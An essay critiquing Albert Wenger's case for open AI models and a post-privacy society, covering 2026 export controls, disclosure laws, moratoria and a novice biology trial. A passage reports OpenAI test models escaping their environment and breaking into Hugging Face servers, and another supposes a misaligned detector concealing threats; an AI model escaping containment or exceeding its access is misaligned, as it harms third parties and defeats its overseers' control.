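On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, including those in the United States. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, explains that Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. On 30 June Anthropic announced, in a notice that Willison quotes, that the department had lifted the controls. According to Stratfor, OpenAI had meanwhile agreed under government pressure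 to release GPT-5.6 at first only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations.

The intervention ended after 18 days, but it was part of a larger government effort to oversee AI, so it may not show that control can stay narrow. Earlier in June, President Trump had signed an executive order to set up a voluntary testing programme. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that the order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" while creating a government benchmark that a licensing system would need. The administration reportedly completed the framework in August without publishing it, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary in name only. In October it was still unclear which models the framework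 covered (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). The non-profit Protect Democracy has sued for information about it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

Secret rules are even harder on newcomers than the complex rules Wenger objects to, because newcomers can't read them, while the largest companies can talk to the officials who apply them.

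Wenger expected governments to suppress open models so that regulating closed companies would make sense. The US government instead restricted closed models, which it could do easily because the companies ran them on their own servers. It couldn't have recalled a model that people had already downloaded. People will see that as a reason to publish weights or to withhold them, depending on whether they mainly fear government power or misuse.

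Restrictions could still spread to open models. Nathan Lambert, who writes about them on Interconnects, warned in *6 months to live for open models* (2026) that this threat was more serious than earlier ones because the government was already taking similar action against closed models. American courts may block such restrictions. Wenger cites the long-standing argument that code is speech protected by the First Amendment, but Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether that protection covers weights. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that recent Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. If so, the growth of control that Wenger fears is less certain than he suggests.

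### Disclosure and API access

Wenger's long-term alternative to both camps is to give up most privacy, so that people can detect dangerous projects early. He accepts that this would take a long time and also proposes short-term measures. Companies would have to disclose what they trained a model on, what the training run cost and which model powers a service, such as an AI therapist.

EU and California laws now cover part of this list. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. California's AB 2013 has required a similar summary for generative AI since January 2026. Neither law requires a list of every work, so a novelist may still be unable to find out whether a model was trained on her books.

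Neither law makes developers publish the cost of a training run. The AI Act comes closer by requiring many developers to record how much computing power they used and show regulators on request. It also requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. California has a similar rule for companion chatbots, but a company can comply with both rules without saying whose model it uses.

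That last item is the most useful on Wenger's list. Publishing the cost of training would show how hard it is to enter the market but wouldn't make entry any easier. Naming the model behind each service would show how many apparently separate products depend on one company, and which would fail if that company withdrew a model, as Anthropic did in June.

Wenger would combine disclosure with mandatory API access. The leading companies already sell access to most of their models, so this duty would matter most when they hold one back. In late June the government allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 only to a small set of approved organisations. A duty to serve everybody would rule out such a staged release unless the duty had a safety exception, and Wenger doesn't mention one. With that exception, a company or a government would again decide who gets access.

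### A voluntary moratorium

For open models, Wenger proposes a temporary voluntary moratorium on "massively larger more capable models", which he much prefers to a government ban. He thinks the moratorium could work because few organisations have the resources to train the next generation of models.

But if only a few organisations can train such models, a government could enforce a ban by watching those few. It wouldn't need to control every programmer and chip buyer, the prospect that made a ban seem intolerable to Wenger. He could reply that training will get cheaper and more organisations will be able to do it. That would make a ban more intrusive over time, but it would also make a voluntary moratorium harder to maintain. His arguments for a moratorium and against a ban therefore rely on inconsistent assumptions about how many organisations can train these models.

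Wenger had also rejected a six-month pause in AI research that spring, partly because the world had failed to coordinate against more obvious threats. His proposed moratorium is less restrictive, since it would allow research and closed models to continue, but it would still require competitors in different countries to trust each other. He doesn't say how long it should last or what counts as massively larger. When he wrote, the largest version of Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model, had 70 billion parameters. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, which has 671 billion.

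Some American companies held back their best models from open release without any formal agreement. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) describes how OpenAI released an open-weight model weaker than GPT-5, which followed two days later. Meta delayed its largest open model and suggested that it might keep future ones closed, citing new safety concerns. This was close to what Wenger had asked for, although both companies also had commercial reasons to keep their best models closed.

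Chinese developers, who now dominate open-weight AI, kept releasing models. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 topped a popular coding benchmark, and Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41* judged it about as good as Anthropic's Opus 4.8, or somewhat better.

That is a problem for any voluntary moratorium, because a company that ignores the moratorium gains the users its rivals have given up. CEPS (2026), a European think tank, similarly argues that closed companies' restraint lasts only until open models catch up. It cites Stanford's AI Index, which put the best closed model 3.3 per cent ahead of the best open one on a leaderboard based on users' preferences.

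Chip controls may now be achieving some of what Wenger wanted from the moratorium. Amodei says they hamper the training of models beyond the reach of US law, which include the strongest open models. If Amodei is right, the slowdown comes from the kind of government power that Wenger hoped a voluntary agreement would make unnecessary.

### The case for and against restricting open weights

The main reason to restrict open weights is that publication is permanent. A developer that finds a dangerous ability in a closed model can block some requests, suspend users or withdraw the model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, add that users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards by training it further for a harmless purpose, and that standard tests often miss the change. They would let developers publish weights only with credible evidence that the risks are under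 control.

Open models can still be dangerous when they are a few months behind the leading closed models. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, told 80,000 Hours that if open models stay about four months behind, defenders are "on a clock" because everyone, including terrorists, will soon have whatever the leading laboratories have just built. The danger depends on how fast people can respond. Software companies can often release a fix within days, but Amodei fears that defences against an engineered virus would take years.

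The open letter counters that closed models can also fail or be stolen, that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure, and that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. An incident in July 2026 supports these points. According to Mishcon de Reya, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its closed models, with some safeguards reduced, when the models escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. OpenAI took about ten days to identify the problem. Meanwhile, Hugging Face's defenders were using commercial models that restricted the abilities they needed. The incident shows that keeping weights closed is not enough to control a model, but it doesn't show that publishing the same models would have been safer.

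The article in AI Frontiers argues that governments should restrict open models only on strong evidence, because otherwise everyone will have to rent essential technology from a handful of companies. Its claim that the best models gave criminals only negligible advantages was plausible when it appeared in August 2025, but is no longer believable for hacking. CEPS reports that the success rate of AI agents on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, rose from 5 to 96 per cent in about two years. The warning about dependence on a few companies has held up better, as Anthropic's customers found in June.

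People on both sides accept some testing before release. Amodei wants it to be mandatory for capable models, open or closed, and even the AI Frontiers article supports requiring, if necessary, outside evaluations that developers share with government institutes. They differ over what should happen when a model does badly. The article proposes that developers make and document a considered decision about release, whereas Özcan and her colleagues would prohibit publishing the weights.

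Wenger could easily accept the first approach, since he wants regulation to aim at more disclosure. He opposes giving anyone the power to forbid publication, as the second would. However, if a test showed that a model could help someone start a pandemic, a published report would warn the public but wouldn't stop the developer from releasing the model. Wenger's moratorium would help only if that developer had chosen to join it.

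## Giving up privacy to keep technology open

Wenger's long-term answer to dangerous technology is to let people keep it but have them give up most of their privacy. He argues that if others could easily discover that someone was building a terrible weapon, governments would not need to control who may use powerful computers and models. In his 2023 post on Continuations about the two camps in AI safety, he calls this post-privacy world the only solution other than "draconian government". He had defended the same view in a 2018 talk at a conference in Berlin, right after Edward Snowden, who had exposed mass surveillance by the US government, argued for privacy there.

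Wenger has one argument about computers and another about destruction, and either could fail without the other.

### Privacy and locked devices

The argument about computers began as a comparison with music piracy. In an early post, *On the Relation Between Privacy And DRM*, Wenger recalls how the entertainment industry tried to prevent copying with digital rights management (DRM), which encrypts songs and films. It failed because a computer has to decrypt a song to play it, and the owner can then copy it. He thinks personal data has the same weakness. A doctor who gives a second opinion on an encrypted X-ray has to display it, and another program on the doctor's computer may capture the screen.

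He writes in World After Capital that preventing this would require stopping people from installing the software they choose, and that even then someone could photograph the screen. He concludes that society can have strong privacy or open general-purpose computing, but not both. He sees the iPhone as a step towards locked devices, since Apple cites privacy as a reason to allow apps only from its own store.

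The comparison with DRM is weaker than it looks. A record label using DRM has to stop listeners from copying a song that their own devices can play. Someone who sends a private message usually trusts the recipient and wants to keep everyone else from reading it, which encryption can do without locking the recipient's device. Malware or a disloyal recipient may still expose the message, so Wenger is right that secrecy is never certain, but imperfect secrecy can be worth having.

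In *More on Privacy and Encryption*, Wenger replied to readers of his DRM post who thought he wanted to abolish privacy overnight. He compared encryption to a front door lock, which keeps out a casual thief but not a determined one, and said that bank balances and medical records should not be public web pages by default. He wanted laws and social norms to provide the remaining protection. For example, a law that punishes a clinic for selling patients' records leaves everybody's computers open.

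In the book he goes much further and wants all health information to be public. He bases this on the benefits of sharing, such as letting machines learn from medical images. The weakness of encryption wouldn't justify it, because although some records will leak, that is no reason to publish the others.

Wenger's argument is stronger when applied to public places. Every phone has a camera, a person's gait is almost as distinctive as a fingerprint, and people leave DNA almost everywhere they go. Restricting the tools that can identify people from this information would also keep those tools from citizens. Some citizens have used facial recognition to identify police officers who had removed the IDs from their uniforms. But being recognisable in public is a much smaller loss than having one's messages and medical history published.

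### Entropy and the basement weapon

Wenger argues that breaking things is easier than making them because of entropy, roughly the physicist's measure of disorder. Matter can be arranged in far more useless ways than useful ones. A wave can destroy a sandcastle that took hours to build, and a bullet can kill a person who took two decades to raise. Wenger infers that technological progress increases the power to destroy faster than the power to create. He fears that anyone might eventually be able to use a basement laboratory to make a virus deadlier than the one that causes Covid-19. Punishing the culprit afterwards would be useless, so people would have to discover the project before it was finished.

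The inference from entropy doesn't hold. Entropy is a reason to expect destroying something to cost less than building it, but not a reason to expect the ratio of destruction cost to building cost to keep falling as technology improves. Defenders also seldom have to rebuild what they protect, so the relevant comparison is between the cost of attacking and the cost of preventing an attack. A vaccine, for example, costs far less than the lives it saves are worth.

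Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, points out in *My techno-optimism* (2023) that life expectancy rose enormously over a century that included two world wars. This is evidence against a steady trend towards destruction, but it can't rule out a single future catastrophe. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises the same worry about entropy as Wenger and adds that a small advantage in intelligence may bring a very large advantage in attack.

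Wenger doesn't need a general law, however, because one sufficiently bad technology would be enough. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes this argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Most have been white or grey, but a black one would by default destroy the civilisation that drew it. The hypothesis is that continued progress will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless at least one of three conditions changes: states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups, countries can't reliably solve global problems together, and human motives vary so much that a few people would cause a catastrophe even if it badly harmed them. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

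His nearest equivalent to the basement weapon is a virus that five semi-skilled people could make in a year and that could kill billions after a single release. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. But if one person in a million did, that would be about 8,000 people, and making the virus would take only five.

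Reducing the number of willing attackers would help only modestly. Suppose nobody knows whether a disaster would take one of them or 100,000, and each factor of ten in between is equally likely. Halving their number then lowers the probability of disaster by log₁₀(2)/5, or about 6 percentage points. Bostrom similarly suggests that halving it might reduce the risk by 5 or 10 per cent. So even if a UBI and closer communities left far fewer people with murderous grievances, Wenger would still need a way to find the rest.

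### A trial with novices

In 2023 Wenger cited research by Kevin Esvelt and colleagues on how language models could give more people access to pandemic viruses. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners do the laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, who worked without human guidance in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks. Their five tasks modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

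The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed all three, which is not a significant difference (P = 0.759).

AI did seem to help with some steps. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The models often supplied wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

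The result is evidence that chatbots in 2025 did not make it easy for a beginner to produce a virus. It provides little evidence about people with training, such as Bostrom's five semi-skilled people, or about the much stronger models released since. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as an estimate of the worst case. The participants also had an easier task than someone working in a basement, who would have to find equipment and materials and then connect all the steps. Still, five beginners completed the core tasks using only the internet, so AI is not the only thing that could bring Wenger's scenario closer. He was describing a future technology, and the trial is useful mainly for judging how soon it might arrive.

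### Neighbours and police

In Wenger's post-privacy world, most information about people would be public by default, and AI systems that share human values would help search it for threats. He denies that this would take extraordinary state power, writing that "observability does not require state power per se". In the small community where he grew up, for example, neighbours checked on anyone who hadn't left the house for a day.

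The village shows that people can watch each other without a state, but somebody would still need the power to act on what they saw. If a person is growing a virus at home and won't open the door to a neighbour, somebody has to force it open, and in a democracy that is a job for the police.

Villagers can also make life miserable for people they disapprove of. In remarks quoted in moera-blog's *Vitalik Buterin on privacy*, Buterin says he used to think that in a well-run society it was probably best for everyone to see everything. He changed his mind partly because he saw how much private citizens can harm each other without breaking the law, and how internet mobs got people fired for their political views. He now thinks people would need some privacy even in a perfectly equal society, so that they could sometimes act without worrying about what others thought.

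A person making a weapon would not announce it, so the evidence would have to come from other people's records, such as a supplier's sales or a neighbour's camera. Wenger's two arguments conflict here, because he wants people to be free to run any software, including encryption, which a terrorist could use to hide plans. His argument about weapons depends on dangerous secrets almost always getting out, but his argument about computers shows only that secrets sometimes do.

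Bostrom describes a system that would close this gap. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI interprets the recordings in real time, and officers respond to anything suspicious. The cameras could record what people typed, so nobody would have to break encryption. Covering the whole world would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of global output. Bostrom says the world might have to build such a system in advance, because a dangerous discovery could leave only hours or days to respond. He doesn't say that governments should build it, and warns that it could protect despots from rebellion. The system is close to the draconian government Wenger wants to avoid, but Wenger doesn't describe a gentler way to find out what someone is doing in a basement.

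### Who runs the detectors

Wenger doesn't say who would operate the AI that looks for threats. If governments ran it, they would gain the power he wants to deny them, and if a few companies ran it, they would have the kind of concentrated control he fears from closed AI. He might prefer to let everyone run a detector on the same public information. That would suit his principles best, but it would also let anyone accuse a neighbour.

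Most of those accusations would probably be false. Suppose 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people are planning an attack, and a detector identifies all of them but also wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand. It would flag about 8 million innocent people, or 1,000 for every attacker. Investigators could use further evidence to narrow down the list, but if most information were public, neighbours might see it before they had done so.

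Openness would also spread whatever the search uncovered. If a group had found an easy way to make a deadly virus, publishing the evidence against them could teach others the method. Somebody would have to keep part of the evidence secret, and that person would have power over what everyone else could know.

The detectors would also have to be trustworthy. Wenger believes it is extremely hard but possible to build a superintelligence that is deeply aligned with humanity in a way that "cannot easily be removed". If he is right, there would be much less danger of an AI turning on people by itself, and human misuse would be the main remaining problem. If alignment remains unreliable, a superintelligent detector might miss threats or conceal them, and it would hold a great deal of information about everyone. Simpler systems could do some of the detection without that risk, such as by checking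 orders for synthetic DNA against a list of known viruses.

Bostrom suggests targeted measures of this sort, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anybody buy a synthesis machine. This would restrict informational freedom much less than general surveillance or control of AI. Wenger accepts that governments have controlled nuclear bomb research, but objects to similar control of AI because AI affects all of computing. DNA synthesis is much narrower, so he could support controls there without giving up his defence of open computers. Such controls would not help against a weapon that people could make from ordinary materials.

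### Defence instead of detection

Like Wenger, Buterin fears both catastrophe and centralised power, but he would respond by making attacks less effective. In *d/acc* (2025), he proposes speeding up technologies that protect people without giving more power to a central authority. He imagines a pandemic in 2042, when air filters are already common. Pocket testers get an update to detect the new virus, and instructions for making a vaccine are expected within weeks. About 60 per cent of people wear masks when their testers find the virus and stay at home if infected, and the outbreak dies away. The testers share readings using cryptography that limits what anyone can learn about a particular person.

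This approach would work whether the virus came from a basement, a government laboratory or an animal, and nobody would have to identify the attacker. It also meets Wenger's challenge to describe a future with both privacy and open technology, at least for this kind of threat. A compromised device would still be a problem, since the person's tester holds the raw reading, but far fewer other people need to see that reading.

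Buterin's plan may take too long. AI safety researchers argued that superintelligence might arrive within about six years, long before the world had built its defences, and Buterin found this criticism especially compelling. If liability rules were not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips, for instance, might stop working unless three international bodies approved them each week. That is a form of locked hardware, but it would not affect laptops and phones, so it would restrict ordinary users much less than the lockdown Wenger fears. More fundamentally, Bostrom points out that favouring protective technology can't by itself solve a problem in which attack keeps its advantage however far technology advances.

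### What privacy protects

Wenger calls privacy "a modern, urban construct" that most people before the eighteenth century would not have recognised. *Privacy, Power, and the Self* (2026) partly supports him. It cites Sarah Igo's history of privacy in America, in which what counts as private has both expanded and shrunk over the past century. But one of its examples is sex between consenting adults, which the law regulated well into the twentieth century. People gained a good deal when that became private, and the change shouldn't be undone just because it is recent.

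The Ethereum Foundation (2025) defines privacy as the freedom to choose what you share, when and with whom, and gives the secret ballot as an everyday example. Wenger hopes a UBI would remove much of the fear of disclosure, since someone who wrote publicly about depression could survive losing a job. He would also make employers disclose more, so that others could detect discrimination. Neither measure would make it safe to publish people's votes, because someone could still bribe or threaten a voter with a secure income and then check how she had voted. Wenger considers democracy an essential condition for a post-privacy world, so he would presumably have to exempt the ballot.

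Wenger concedes that in some countries exposing a person's sexual orientation or political activity can be deadly. He answers the objection that oppressive governments would exploit public information by saying that democracy and the rule of law have to be secure. He adds that openness makes a dictatorial takeover harder, because public tax records show who is profiting from political change. That is a good reason to publish politicians' tax records, but not a nurse's medical file. And if a democracy did fail, the next government would have everything people had already disclosed. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin describes how authoritarian governments already let protests go ahead and then quietly pursue the participants. He fears that AI could make such a regime permanent.

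Christopher Poole, who founded the message board 4chan, has defended privacy because it lets people have several online identities. Wenger answers that keeping them separate causes anxiety and that transparency is healthier. He cites research associating inauthentic online self-presentation with anxiety and neurosis. But that association may exist because anxious people are more likely to hide, and a pseudonym isn't always inauthentic, since a gay teenager with hostile parents may only be able to be honest when using one.

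### "I didn't make a dent"

Wenger accepts that his proposal requires "massive changes" to protect people from the consequences of disclosure. He says these would eventually have to happen everywhere that people have free access to powerful technology, and that other places would choose draconian control. In *What Now?*, a post written after his book, he says he "didn't make a dent" in more than a decade of calling for dramatic changes to society, and that he failed to build enough of an audience or momentum for his ideas. He intends to keep developing them, but thinks the "regression" now under way could last for generations.

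His failure to persuade people matters because the changes he sought would make disclosure safe. It doesn't show that he was wrong, but if those changes take generations, dangerous technology may well arrive first, and the post-privacy world would come too late to help with the models that companies are releasing now. Starting with disclosure and adding the protections later would be worse, since people would be exposed while they could still lose their jobs or their freedom.

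The post also describes a country in which the rule of law has been undermined for years. Wenger recommends resisting through the courts, state and local governments, and peaceful protest, and expects the authorities to use agents provocateurs. Protest organisers in those conditions have good reason to keep their plans and members' names private. The priorities he set out in *More on Privacy and Encryption* suit that situation better than his later proposal. He wanted first to stop secret mass surveillance by governments, and then to extend anti-discrimination law to known medical conditions. Governments could do both without making anyone's records public, though neither would uncover a weapon in a basement.
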